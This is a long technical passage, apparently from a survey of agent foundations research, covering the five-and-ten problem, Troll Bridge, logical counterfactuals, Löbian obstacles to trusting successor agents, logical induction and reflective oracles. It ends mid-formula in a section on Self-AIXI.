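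Suppose the formal system proves that taking the ten yields nothing. It also proves from the world's code that taking the ten yields $10. Both can be true only if the agent doesn't take the ten, so the system proves that the agent won't take it. But then the rule makes the agent take it, and the system has proved something false. So a system that proves only truths can't prove that taking the ten yields nothing.

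To get past this step, the agent must know that no proof about its own choice exists, and it could search forever without finding that out. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (Slepnev, 2011) therefore gives the agent an oracle, an imaginary device that correctly determines whether any given sentence is provable. No program can do this for every sentence. With the oracle, the agent always finishes, but if it can't prove a utility for some action, it gives up without choosing an action.

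A real program can approximate the rule with two time-limited searches, the first for proofs about its own choice and the second for proofs about utilities. The first search must cover somewhat longer proofs than the second. Then, if the second search could find a bad proof, the first could find a proof that the agent won't take the action, which the argument above rules out. Longer bad proofs may exist, but the agent won't find them, and it may also miss correct proofs that are too long.

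*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) shows that an oracle without the rule isn't enough. The paper's agent has a list of possible utilities for each action and keeps the first one on each list that the oracle confirms. It takes the five if the list for the ten starts with 0 and the list for the five starts with 5, but takes the ten if both lists start with the highest possible amount. Benson-Tilsen proves that only starting with the highest amount guarantees the best action in every world of this simple kind. This order works like Nesov's rule, because any action the agent had proved it wouldn't take would look as good as possible.

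Benson-Tilsen finds this unsatisfying because the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge and might delete the rule if it could. The protection also covers only an agent's judgments about itself. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) consider a program that always answers "Low", though High would yield 3, Medium 2 and Low 1. They apply a search that starts with the best outcome. The system can prove that the program won't answer "Medium", so it can also prove that if the program answers "Medium", it gets 3. If the search considers Medium first, it names Medium as the program's best choice. Soares and Fallenstein ask whether a rock with the word "Low" written on it is an agent, and what it would mean for the rock to choose "High".

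### Troll Bridge

A different bad proof is possible even with the oracle and the rule. Demski's *Troll Bridge*, which presents results by Sam Eisenstat, describes an agent that can cross a bridge, for a utility of 10, or wade through a stream, for 0. If the agent crosses for a bad reason, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. In the first version, a bad reason means crossing when Peano arithmetic, the agent's formal system, is inconsistent. The agent crosses only if it has proved that crossing yields at least 0.

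Mathematicians almost universally believe that arithmetic is consistent, so the bridge should be safe. But the agent can prove that crossing would kill it:

1. Suppose "if I cross, I get −10" is provable, and suppose the agent crosses.
2. Since it crosses, it must also have proved that crossing yields 0 or 10.
3. These results contradict each other, so arithmetic proves that the agent doesn't cross. But the agent does cross, and arithmetic can prove this too by following the program's steps. So arithmetic is inconsistent.
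4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
5. So if "if I cross, I get −10" is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, it is provable.

Staying off the bridge is reasonable for an agent that acts only on proofs, since by Gödel's theorem it can't prove that arithmetic is consistent. Demski objects that the agent should be unsure what would happen if it crossed, but is certain that the bridge would blow up.

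The certainty is more harmful if the agent weighs probabilities. Nesov's rule then becomes "cross if the probability of crossing is 0", and the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of this rule. The agent concludes from a similar proof that crossing would end in an explosion. It refuses to cross even if a safe crossing would gain it 10 and an explosion would lose it only 0.000001. In another version, the agent learns from experience and sometimes crosses at random, which the troll also punishes. This agent may cross safely many times, then find the proof and never cross again.

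A commenter replied that the reasoning seems sane, because the agent could cross only by proving its own consistency, and that would mean it was inconsistent. Demski answered that a chess player hasn't evaluated a move if they reject it because only a mad person would make it, and believe this only because they never make it themselves. This is a good objection to the agent's reasoning, but Demski conceded that it wouldn't make the agent cross. Dropping Nesov's rule wouldn't help either, because the more common five-and-ten proofs would return.

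### Counterfactuals that are not implications

These failures suggest that the agent needs a different kind of "if". A logical counterfactual is a claim about what would happen if a program returned something that it logically cannot return. The orthodox view in philosophy is that every counterfactual with an impossible "if" part is true. Williamson, in *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics*, introduces the dispute over this view with an example about whales. On the orthodox view, it is true that if whales were fish they would behave differently, and also true that if whales were fish they would behave exactly as they do.

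Jenny (2018) argues in *Counterpossibles in Science* that some claims about what would follow from something impossible are false. For example, no program can decide which formulas of first-order logic are valid. If one could, a program could also solve the halting problem, but it wouldn't follow that a program could decide every question in arithmetic. An agent would need a method for drawing similar distinctions between its own options.

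Scott Garrabrant conjectured that the length of proofs might provide one. Roughly, if a short proof leads from an assumption to a result, and only a much longer proof or none leads to the opposite, then the first result is what would happen if the assumption were true. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes an agent that can take a sure 5 or an action that pays 10 if arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't. The agent takes the second action only if it can prove that it would get 10. As at the bridge, a short proof shows that the second action would yield 0. If the agent searches only for proofs up to a certain length, every proof that the action would yield 10 is much longer, so the conjecture wrongly implies that the action would yield 0.

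The post traces the error to reasoning backwards. The proof starts from the agent's action and infers that a successful search must have caused it. Causal reasoning avoids this by cutting the link between an action and its causes, but the example shows that logic still lacks a good equivalent.

Putting an action into the world's code and running it cuts the link. In the five-and-ten problem, this method terminates with the right answer and needs no proofs, but it fails in Newcomb's problem when the predictor's code differs from the agent's. Soares and Fallenstein consider a diagram in which changing the output of the agent's algorithm also changes everything that depends on it. They could not say how to draw the diagram in general, or how a change should spread to programs that only resemble the agent. Until someone specifies both, there is no procedure whose termination can be checked.

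Demski later argued in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021) that an agent's counterfactual expectations should equal its ordinary conditional ones, because otherwise someone could sell it a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. But Demski still regards Troll Bridge as a problem for this view.

### Testing instead of proving

An agent could also learn the payoffs of its actions from experience, but this alone doesn't solve the five-and-ten problem. Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, considers an agent that gets its probabilities from a market of betting programs. A trader rich enough to sway these probabilities bets that the agent will do badly if it takes the ten. The agent believes the trader and takes the five. The bet is void whenever the agent takes the five, so the trader never loses money on it.

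If the agent takes each action at random now and then, it learns to prefer the ten. But some actions are too dangerous to try, and an action taken at random may have different results from the same action taken as a policy. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone applying for a job as a security guard to an interviewer who can read the applicant's code. A rare, random theft might benefit the applicant, because the interviewer can't foresee it, but the interviewer wouldn't hire an applicant whose policy was to steal.

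Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, give up on assigning a value to untaken actions. Their agent faces an endless series of decisions. Each time, it picks an option, estimates its reward on a scale from 0 to 1, and then sees only the reward it gets. It also has a list of hypotheses, which are programs that recommend an option and promise a reward. The agent tests a hypothesis by following its recommendation. It counts as a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions:

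- In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than its rewards.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must have evidence against it. Added up over the tests, the rewards minus the promises must fall without limit as the agent goes on rejecting the hypothesis.

One test can lower that total by at most 1, so the second condition requires infinitely many tests.

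In the five-and-ten problem, $10 counts as a reward of 1 and $5 as 0.5. An agent that always took the five and estimated 0.5 would break the second condition. The hypothesis "take the ten and get 1" always promises more than that estimate, and the agent gets 1 whenever it tests the hypothesis. The total therefore stays at 0, so the agent can reject the hypothesis only finitely many times. After that, its estimate must be 1, and by the first condition its average reward must approach 1. The share of rounds in which it takes the ten therefore also approaches 1.

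More generally, if the agent can efficiently identify an option that gives at least a certain reward whenever the agent takes it, its long-run average reward will be at least that high. This holds even when the options depend on the agent's own code. Suppose the first option always gives a reward of 0.5, and the second gives 1 if the agent's program picks the first and 0 if it picks the second. An agent that knew everything its code implied would know which option it was about to pick and would prefer the other. The inductive agent finds that it gets 0 whenever it takes the second option, and learns to take the first.

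Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent by running an auction before each decision. Each hypothesis recommends an option and bids the reward it predicts, up to its current wealth. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and uses the bid as its estimate. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward, so it loses wealth when it bids too high. Each hypothesis also receives an allowance, such as 1/(n·i²) for the i-th hypothesis in round n. Its total allowance grows without limit, so even a discredited hypothesis can eventually afford another test, but the growth is slow. In a million rounds the first hypothesis receives about 14.4, so if its recommendations always earn 0 and it must bid at least 0.5 to win, it gets only about 28 tests. The total allowance across all hypotheses also limits how much the agent can overestimate, so after a million rounds the average overestimate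 is at most about 0.00002.

The agent finishes every decision if its hypotheses finish their computations, because only finitely many of them take part in any round. But the agent must be at least slightly slower than the hypotheses it considers. If it were as fast, a hypothesis could compute what the agent was about to do, recommend something else and promise 1. The agent would never test that hypothesis, which would break the second condition.

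The guarantees don't cover any particular decision. Offered a choice between a sure amount and a bet that pays 1 if a remote binary digit of π is 1, the agent eventually learns to bet when the sure amount is below 0.5, if it can't predict the digits better than chance, but its early choices could be anything. When two such agents play a prisoner's dilemma against each other, they can learn to cooperate, but they can also settle close to any other pattern that gives each more than it could secure alone.

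The agent can never stop testing, because it learns nothing about actions it doesn't take, and a hypothesis that failed a hundred times may yield the promised rewards from then on. This makes the theory a poor guide where one bad trial could be fatal. The agent also considers only the reward from the current decision, ignoring any effect on later ones. And it is sure to learn to cross a bridge only if crossing is rewarded every time, so a troll that blows up the bridge during tests can still stop the agent from crossing.

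## Trusting a later self that reasons in the same way

A person or program can share a goal with its later self and still have no proof that the later self will reason correctly. Suppose a program is about to hand over to an improved version of itself with the same goals. It can't check every action in advance, because its successor will have new information and more time to think, which is also why the program leaves later decisions to it. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) adopts Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff's "Vingean principle", which requires a theory of trust to work even when the earlier agent can't predict what the later one will do. The earlier agent then needs a general rule that any action its successor proves safe is safe.

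In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (2014), Fallenstein and Soares studied what an agent could do with such a rule. Their agent has a default action, such as doing nothing, and a component that suggests alternatives. The agent doesn't fully trust this component, so each suggestion must come with a proof that its expected utility is at least as high as the default's. The agent takes the suggested action if the proof is valid and the default action otherwise.

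Now suppose the suggestion is to hand over to a successor of the same design. The agent would like to argue as follows:

1. In any situation, the successor will either take its own default action or take an action that it has proved to be at least as good.
2. Whatever the successor proves is true.
3. So whatever the successor does will be at least as good as its default.
4. A successor that always took its default would do at least as well as my default does now.
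5. So handing over is at least as good as my default.

The first step follows from the successor's code, and the fourth is a claim about the world that the agent may be able to prove. Nothing in the argument depends on knowing what the successor will see or do. The second step is the rule of trust. If the agent reasons in a formal system T and the successor in T′, then T must prove, for every property φ,

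for every n, if T′ proves φ(n), then φ(n),

where the number n can encode a situation and an action.

### The Löbian obstacle

If both agents used the same system, so that T′ is T, applying the rule to "0 = 1" would let T prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this strength can't do that.

By Löb's theorem, the agent could accept its successor's proof that an action is safe only if its own system already proved the action safe, which is the work the rule was meant to spare it. If the designers add the rule to T as an axiom, T proves every statement. Fallenstein and Soares point out that T would prove, for instance, that every possible action is at least as good as the successor's default, which would make the default the worst possible policy.

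Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle. The agent's designers believe that what T proves is true, so they expect the agent to do at least as well as its default. The agent can't use this argument to reach the same conclusion about an exact copy of itself.

Restricting the rule to proofs up to some length k doesn't help, because of the bounded version of Löb's theorem. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) states that if T can prove, for all large enough k, that a proof of φ(k) of length at most k would guarantee φ(k), then T has such a proof for all large enough k. The same theorem also lets programs cooperate. If a program cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma only when it finds a proof, of length at most k, that the other player will cooperate, then two copies of it cooperate when k is large enough. Each can prove that the other will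 cooperate, although neither can prove that the other's reasoning is sound in general.

The obstacle also affects the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself once it has proved that rewriting is better than carrying on. Fallenstein and Soares treat carrying on as a rewrite into an identical machine. The machine can't prove that this identical machine is consistent. An inconsistent machine could accept a "proof" in favor of any action, and that action might happen to be the best one available. The original machine can't rule this out, so it can't prove that any rewrite is strictly better than carrying on.

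### Systems that get weaker

An agent can still trust a successor that uses a weaker system. Let T₀ be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Let T₁ be T₀ together with the rule for trusting T₀, let T₂ be T₁ together with the rule for trusting T₁, and so on. No system in this series needs a rule for trusting itself, and all of them are consistent given an assumption about very large infinite sets that mathematicians also use to prove ZFC consistent.

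An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅. After seven handovers the agent uses T₀ and can't justify another handover by this argument. A chain of n successors needs n levels of trust above T₀. The designers can start at whatever level they like, but they must choose that level at the outset. Each successor may have a faster computer and more knowledge of the world, but it must accept fewer mathematical principles than the agent that built it.

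### The procrastination paradox

The obstacle can look like a technicality that a cleverer logic would remove. Fallenstein and Soares use an example to show what can go wrong when an agent does trust itself. An agent wants someone to press a button and doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button, which is its default, or do nothing, in which case it will be in exactly the same situation at the next step. It reasons:

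1. Suppose I don't press the button now.
2. At the next step I will either press it or have proved that a later self will press it even if I don't.
3. If I have proved that, it is true.
4. Either way, someone will press the button.
5. So I don't need to press it now.

The agent does nothing, and since every later step is the same, no self ever presses the button. Unlike Ruth, who procrastinated because she cared less about later days, this agent cares about all days equally and never changes its mind about what it wants. Its only mistake is to predict that a later self will press the button, and each later self makes the same mistake.

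A commenter on the forum post *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* says the error is a missing base case. In the argument, each self's conclusion is true if the next self's is, but no self's conclusion is shown to be true for any other reason. The paradox can't arise if every chain of successors ends.

Suppose the eighth step is the last chance to press the button. The self at that step has no successor to leave the job to, so it presses, provided that its system proves only truths. The seventh self is then right to wait, and so are the six before it. The weakening systems, from T₇ for the first self down to T₀ for the eighth, are enough for this reasoning. Even without a deadline, an agent that began with T₇ and dropped a level at each step would press by the eighth, because at T₀ it could no longer prove that a successor would do it.

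An agent that uses plain ZFC throughout presses the button immediately because it can't prove that waiting is safe. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as ZFC's way of solving the procrastination paradox. Any repair that lets an agent trust its successors must not bring the paradox back.

Yudkowsky's *The Procrastination Paradox* reports a theorem by Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong about any endless series of systems that extend Peano arithmetic and in which each system proves that the next is sound, meaning that the next proves only truths. All the systems in such a series have only "nonstandard" models. This means that their axioms can't all be true of the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and can hold only in structures that contain further "numbers" larger than all of these. Such a system could consistently prove that someone presses the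 button at step n, but n might be one of the extra numbers, a step that no self will ever reach.

### Trusting a successor about some things only

Fallenstein constructed an endless series of sound systems by limiting what each one accepts from the next. The system Tₙ trusts Tₙ₊₁ only about statements of the form "for every time t, such and such holds", where a computer could check the claim for any particular t. One such claim is "the agent has not destroyed the world by time t". Because the series is endless, an agent can approve any number of successors.

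The restriction excludes the goal that caused the trouble, "someone will press the button at some time", because if that statement is false, no finite amount of waiting shows it. The restriction allows "the world is intact at every time t", which, if false, fails at some definite time, when a check will show it.

Many goals can be rewritten to fit the restriction if the agent discounts the future. Let each step's utility lie between 0 and 1, and let γ_t be the weight on step t, with all the weights adding up to a finite total. An action a is at least as good as the default d if, for all times S and R,

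(utility of a up to S) + (all the weight after S) ≥ (utility of d up to R),

where both utilities are sums weighted by γ_t. The left side is the most that a could still achieve, given what it has achieved by S, and the right side is the least that d can end up with, given what it has achieved by R. If the utilities and weights are computable, along with the total weight, a computer can check each pair of times.

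Discounting also gives the agent a reason to press the button. If a press t steps from now is worth 0.9^t, pressing now yields 1 and waiting yields at most 0.9, so no sound system proves that waiting is at least as good. But an agent that discounts in this way can't have a goal whose success depends on the whole of an endless future. For example, it can't want a civilisation to last forever and regard no finite duration as almost as good.

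An agent could test a successor by some means other than proof, but such tests have limits too. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove that no check that always finishes can accept every real improvement and nothing else. A candidate successor can defeat any such check by running the check on its own code and improving on the current program only if the check rejects that code, much as the contrary program defeats its predictor. A randomized check that errs at most a third of the time can't exist either. These proofs rely on a candidate built to defeat the check, whereas the Löbian obstacle arises even with an honest copy of the agent.

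Moser and colleagues show that the guarantees hold again if each test run has a time limit and there are finitely many candidates, because the agent can then try them all. But the guarantees apply only to the score within the time limit. They construct a series of updates that each raise this score while lowering the true score. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise accepts that a system can't fully certify its successor, and settles for approximate trust over a limited period.

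### Logical induction

An agent might instead treat its successor's conclusions as probably true. Demski and colleagues credit Armstrong with observing in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not carry over to probabilistic reasoning. That alone isn't enough, since Fallenstein and Soares report that an early probabilistic system by Paul Christiano and others falls into the procrastination paradox in almost the same way as the proof-based systems.

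*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them day by day. A separate process slowly produces proofs, and the program estimates which statements are true before the proofs arrive. Its probabilities work like market prices. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 60 cents corresponds to a probability of 0.6.

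The traders are all the programs that can compute their orders in a time that grows no faster than some power of the number of days. A sequence of prices is a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Suppose a long list of statements follows a simple pattern that makes all of them provable, but each proof takes years. If the price of each new statement stayed at 60 cents, a trader programmed to use the pattern could buy a share every day and make 40 cents on each. The price must therefore approach $1 long before the proofs appear. No quick method predicts the distant decimal digits of π, so the probability assigned to a given digit being 7 approaches 0.1.

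The program sets prices by working out how the traders would respond to every possible set of prices and looking for a set at which they would have nothing to gain. Such a set is a fixed point of a rule that raises the price of whatever the traders would buy and lowers the price of whatever they would sell. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists because traders must respond continuously to prices. The program finds an approximation by brute-force search, accurate enough that the traders' combined orders on day n can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars, which adds up to at most a dollar over all days.

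This procedure also works for statements about the prices themselves. One example is "On day n, the probability of this statement will be below 0.8." If the price is below 80 cents, the statement is true and traders buy; if it is 80 cents or more, the statement is false and they sell. As n grows, the price on day n approaches 80 cents, and no fast trader can tell whether it will be below 80 cents.

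A logical inductor based on Peano arithmetic also comes to trust arithmetic, in a limited sense. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the inductor's probability that arithmetic has no proof of a contradiction in f(n) or fewer symbols approaches 1 as n grows. The same holds for ZFC, a stronger system, if ZFC is consistent, so this kind of trust doesn't require the trusted system to be weaker. But the inductor's probability that arithmetic contains no contradiction at all converges to a number strictly between 0 and 1.

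### How a logical inductor trusts its later estimates

Garrabrant and colleagues' first main result about later estimates is that an inductor's current probability for a statement is approximately the probability it expects to assign on a later day. If the inductor expects to become more confident, it becomes more confident now. Armstrong's second condition for learning values has the same form.

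The second result concerns what the inductor would believe if it learned that its later probability will be high. Let P_m(φ) be the probability of φ on a later day m, and let E_n be the inductor's expectation on day n. Then

E_n[1(φ)·I(P_m(φ) > p)] ≳ p·E_n[I(P_m(φ) > p)].

Here 1(φ) is 1 if φ is true and 0 if it is false. The function I is 0 if the later probability is at most p, 1 if it exceeds p by more than a small margin δ, and linear in between. The sign ≳ means that any amount by which the left side falls short of the right shrinks to zero as n grows, for sequences of statements that a fast program can generate. Dividing both sides by the expectation of I shows that, roughly, the inductor now gives φ a probability of at least p, conditional on later giving it a probability above p. For example, the inductor may give φ a probability of 0.3 today, but at least 0.95 conditional on later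 giving it a probability above 0.95.

The function I must rise gradually to handle paradoxical statements. Let φ be "On day m, the probability of this statement will be below 0.5." If the later probability turns out to be 0.5 or more, φ is false, so an agent that learned this should give φ a probability of 0 instead of trusting the later estimate. The inductor's later probability for such a statement settles very close to 0.5. With a margin of fixed width, I gives almost no weight to probabilities barely above 0.5, so both sides of the formula approach 0 and the result still holds. The inductor can therefore trust its later self about ordinary statements and still expect to do better than that self on paradoxical ones.

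### From estimates to decisions

Garrabrant and colleagues state that their program is not a decision-making algorithm. It is computable but far too slow to use. Its guarantees concern the long run, so they don't show that the inductor's trust in its later self is justified on the particular day it has to decide whether to hand over to that self.

The inductor's usefulness also depends on the question. If a series of selves never presses the button, then for any computable f, the inductor eventually assigns almost no probability to a press within f(n) steps. But unless its axioms rule out a press, the probability it assigns to some self eventually pressing doesn't converge to 0. Even an accurate estimate of what is true doesn't establish what would happen if the agent took an action it won't take, as the five-and-ten problem showed.

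Demski and colleagues define trust in terms of decisions. An agent trusts its later self if it wouldn't prefer to modify that self, given the chance. Their agents follow updateless decision theory, which recommends the action the agent would have wanted to commit to before it observed anything. In one version, the agent picks a complete policy in a single calculation. Demski and colleagues show that this agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself, provided that outcomes depend only on its behavior. They find this result unsatisfying because the later self has nothing left to work out, so the earlier self isn't really trusting it.

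The other version chooses its response to each observation separately, which can go wrong. Suppose the agent presses a red or a green button, forgets which, and then chooses again, knowing this is the second time. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice and nothing otherwise. If it believes its other self presses red with probability q, red is worth 5q and green 10(1 − q), so it presses red whenever q is above 2/3. Both selves can therefore press red, each correctly predicting the other, even though the first would gain $5 by rewriting the second to press green and pressing green itself.

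Demski and colleagues prove that this version doesn't strictly prefer to rewrite itself if such coordination problems don't arise and some further conditions hold. The agent needs to know that its later self will follow the same decision rule, but it doesn't need to know which action the rule will select. The proof also assumes that each rewrite changes only one response, and that the agent values its later self's choice at least as highly as it would if it knew which action that would be. They compare this last assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and regard it as almost a violation of the Vingean principle.

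They would like to replace this foresight with a logical inductor's estimates, but two difficulties remain. Updateless agents act on their earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's earliest prices can be almost anything. The agent would also need probabilities for what it might later believe, and a statement listing all its later prices is far longer than any it has priced so far. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modified inductor that deals with the second difficulty. Demski and colleagues conjecture that further conditions would yield a theorem about trust. An unsigned note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, argues that an agent can learn the required foresight from experience, with an average error that shrinks to zero. This works best for changes that the agent can try repeatedly. As Demski and colleagues point out, an agent can't learn this way whether a permanent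 change to itself was good, because at any finite time most of the consequences are still to come.

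## Reflective oracles: consistent self-prediction through randomised answers

A logical inductor becomes accurate about itself only in the long run. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) describes an imaginary device that is accurate from the start, even about programs that consult it. A halting oracle can tell whether any ordinary program will finish, but it can't in general predict programs that consult it, because they could do the opposite of what it predicts. A reflective oracle avoids this problem by answering some questions at random.

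### What the oracle must answer

The programs here can toss coins, consult the oracle, and output 0 or 1. A question to the oracle consists of a program M and a fraction p, and it asks whether M outputs 1 with a probability above p. The oracle answers 1 for yes and 0 for no, under two rules:

- If M outputs 1 with a probability above p, the answer is 1.
- If M outputs 1 with a probability below p, the answer is 0.

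If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds. Each answer is drawn independently, so two programs that make the same query can get different answers.

The contrary program can now ask the oracle about itself:

```
contrary():
    source = my own source code
    if oracle(source, 1/2) is 1:
        return 0
    otherwise:
        return 1
```

Let a be the probability that the oracle answers 1, so that the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − a. If 1 − a were above 1/2, the first rule would make a equal to 1, and the program would never output 1. If 1 − a were below 1/2, the second rule would make a equal to 0, and the program would always output 1. Both cases are contradictory, so the program and the oracle must each give 1 with probability exactly 1/2. If the query used 0.7 instead of 1/2, then by the same argument the program would output 1 with probability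 0.7 and the oracle would answer 1 with probability 0.3.

A prediction about the contrary agent at the start could be correct only if the agent used a weighted coin. This program instead gets all its randomness from the oracle's answer.

Some programs may run forever. The oracle assigns each of these a number q and answers as if the program outputs 1 with probability q. If a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise never finishes, q can be anything from 0.3 to 0.5.

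### Why such an oracle exists

The two rules refer to what programs do, which depends on the oracle's answers, so it isn't obvious that any oracle can satisfy them for every program at once. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that one can. Imagine an infinite table with two kinds of entries. One kind gives the probability that the oracle answers 1 to each question, and the other gives the probability that each program outputs 1. The proof describes how to correct such a table:

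1. For a question about M and p, look up M's output probability. If it is above p, change the oracle's entry to 1. If it is below p, change the entry to 0. If it equals p, any entry from 0 to 1 is allowed.
2. For a program's output probability, follow the program for one step. If it halts with an output, the entry is that output. If it does an ordinary calculation, copy the entry for the program in its new state. If it tosses a coin or consults the oracle, take the average of the entries for the states it might reach, weighted by their probabilities in the old table.

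A table that needs no correction describes a reflective oracle. For the contrary program, the only entries that need no correction are 1/2 for both the oracle's answer and the output.

Kakutani's theorem shows that such a table exists, using a version Ky Fan proved in 1952 that covers infinite tables. The theorem requires the set of allowed corrections to be convex, and it is, because each corrected entry is either a single number or can be anything from 0 to 1. The theorem's other conditions also hold. Brouwer's theorem doesn't apply, because the required answer jumps from 0 to 1 as a program's output probability passes p.

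This proof doesn't show how to find the table, but Fallenstein and colleagues give a construction for a finite set of programs that query the oracle only about one another, and only a limited number of times. They turn the queries into a game between many players, and any method for finding an equilibrium of that game yields the oracle's answers.

### Predicting a program without running it

The oracle answers only yes or no, but a series of answers gives a full prediction. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3. The oracle answers no when asked whether the probability is above 1/2, yes for 1/4, and no for 3/8 and 5/16. The probability must therefore be between 0.25 and 0.3125. Each question halves the range, so ten questions narrow it to less than a thousandth.

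This search uses the program's code but never runs it, so it avoids the endless loop in Ruth's first program. A forecast that came from ten questions to the oracle would take ten steps, and the program would then choose an action.

A program can't always find its exact probability by searching. When the contrary program searches for its own probability, the first query is whether it is above 1/2, and the oracle's answer is random. If the answer is yes, the later answers close in on 1/2 from above, and otherwise they close in from below. The search can narrow the probability to any desired precision, but it can't establish that the value is exactly 1/2 rather than slightly more or less. According to *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024), this uncertainty protects the oracle from contradiction.

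Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benja Fallenstein proved in 2016 that at least one reflective oracle is limit-computable, which means an ordinary program can approximate it in a weak sense. For each question, the program can produce an endless series of guesses that converges to the probability that the oracle answers 1. But it can't calculate a maximum error for any guess, as a program approximating π can, so someone who had to act on the hundredth guess wouldn't know whether it was nearly right or completely wrong.

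### Choosing with the oracle's help

Suppose an agent has two actions, 0 and 1, with expected utilities u(0) and u(1) on a scale from 0 to 1. Fallenstein and colleagues define a program E that outputs 1 with probability

(u(1) − u(0) + 1)/2.

The probability that E outputs 1 is above 1/2 exactly when action 1 is better. The agent asks the oracle whether it is above 1/2 and takes the action the oracle returns. In the five-and-ten problem, let action 1 be taking the ten, with a utility of 1, and action 0 be taking the five, with a utility of 0.5. E then outputs 1 with probability 0.75, so the agent takes the ten.

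The agent doesn't search for proofs, so it avoids the errors that Löb's theorem can cause. But it still needs information about what would happen after each action. Fallenstein and colleagues assume that it has a version of the world program in which either action can be substituted for the agent's own choice. The oracle doesn't supply this version, and the substitution can still fail in problems like Newcomb's.

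When the world contains several agents of this kind, their choices form a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match; otherwise the second wins. If either player favored one side, the other could exploit this, so the oracle's answers must lead both to choose heads half the time.

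Death in Damascus works similarly if Death decides where to wait by running the man's program. If the man's probability of staying were anything but 0.55, one city would be strictly better for him, and the oracle would have to return it. He would then always choose that city, which would contradict the probability assumed. So he stays with probability 0.55, the same figure that cautious deliberation reached. But Death's run of the program gets its own random answer from the oracle, so the two runs agree with probability 0.55² + 0.45², or 50.5 percent, and the man survives almost half the time. The oracle gives correct odds for his choice, but nobody can use it to build the infallible Death of the original story.

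### A grain of truth

AIXI is Marcus Hutter's idealised agent. It starts by giving some probability to every environment that a computer program could produce, with simpler environments getting more, and updates these probabilities as it observes the world. At each step, it takes the first action of the plan with the highest expected total of discounted future rewards.

AIXI is not computable, so a world that contains a second AIXI is not among the environments it considers, and it may never learn to predict the other agent. Its prior lacks what the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer called a "grain of truth" in 1993. A prior has a grain of truth if it gives positive probability to what is actually the case, including how other agents behave.

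A small grain of truth is enough for learning. If the true hypothesis starts with probability w, the agent's total expected prediction error over all time is at most log₂(1/w) bits. For a hypothesis that starts at one in a thousand, the limit is about ten bits.

The difficulty is finding a set of policies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that set. Suppose two agents each consider a list of policies that the other might follow, and the first agent's best policy isn't on the second agent's list. Adding it changes the second agent's beliefs, which may change the second agent's best policy to one that isn't on the first agent's list. Adding that policy may change the first agent's best policy again, and so on. The lists have to be a fixed point of this process.

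Kalai and Lehrer gave a simple example for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, using a list of policies. Each policy cooperates either forever or until a set date, after which it defects, but if anyone defects earlier, it defects from then on. An agent that expects the other player to follow a policy on the list does best to cooperate until shortly before it expects the other to stop. If either player defects before then, the agent expects the other to keep defecting, so it does best to defect too. The resulting policy is also on the list, so the list is complete, but it works only for this game.

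Wyeth and colleagues build a much larger set. They fix one reflective oracle and include every policy that a program can carry out with its help. The set contains its own best responses for three reasons:

1. Someone can list every such program. If a program sometimes fails to answer, the oracle fills in the missing probabilities, so every program on the list yields a complete policy.
2. One policy in the set gives every other policy some weight, and an agent can use it as a forecast of an unknown player. By Kleene's recursion theorem, the program for this policy can refer to its own predictions.
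3. A program with the oracle can estimate the value of each action as closely as it likes, but no estimate can confirm an exact tie. Asking the oracle to compare the actions, as above, settles the choice even then.

John Nachbar proved in 1997 that in many games no set of policies can meet four plausible conditions. One condition is that for every randomised policy in the set, the set also contains a deterministic one that only takes actions to which the randomised policy gives at least some fixed probability. This solution gets around the theorem because the oracle's set of policies breaks that condition. The set includes a policy that at step t queries the oracle about what the t-th program on the list would do, and then does the opposite. Every deterministic policy in the set is on the list, so at the matching step it takes an action that the oracle-querying policy never takes at that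 step.

Wyeth and colleagues use the set to prove that agents who know the rules of a repeated game, but not each other's policies, eventually play approximately as in a Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies with heavy discounting, each agent ends up choosing heads about half the time. The oracle's answers make the two actions equally good, and its randomness determines which one the agent takes, so neither agent has to want to be unpredictable.

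### Self-AIXI

AIXI doesn't need a forecast of its later actions, because it plans them all. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, propose Self-AIXI, which optimises only its present action and predicts the rest. If h is everything the agent has done and observed so far, it chooses the action a with the highest value of

Q(h, a) = Σ_e ξ(e | h, a)·[(1 − γ)·r + γ·V(h, a, e)],

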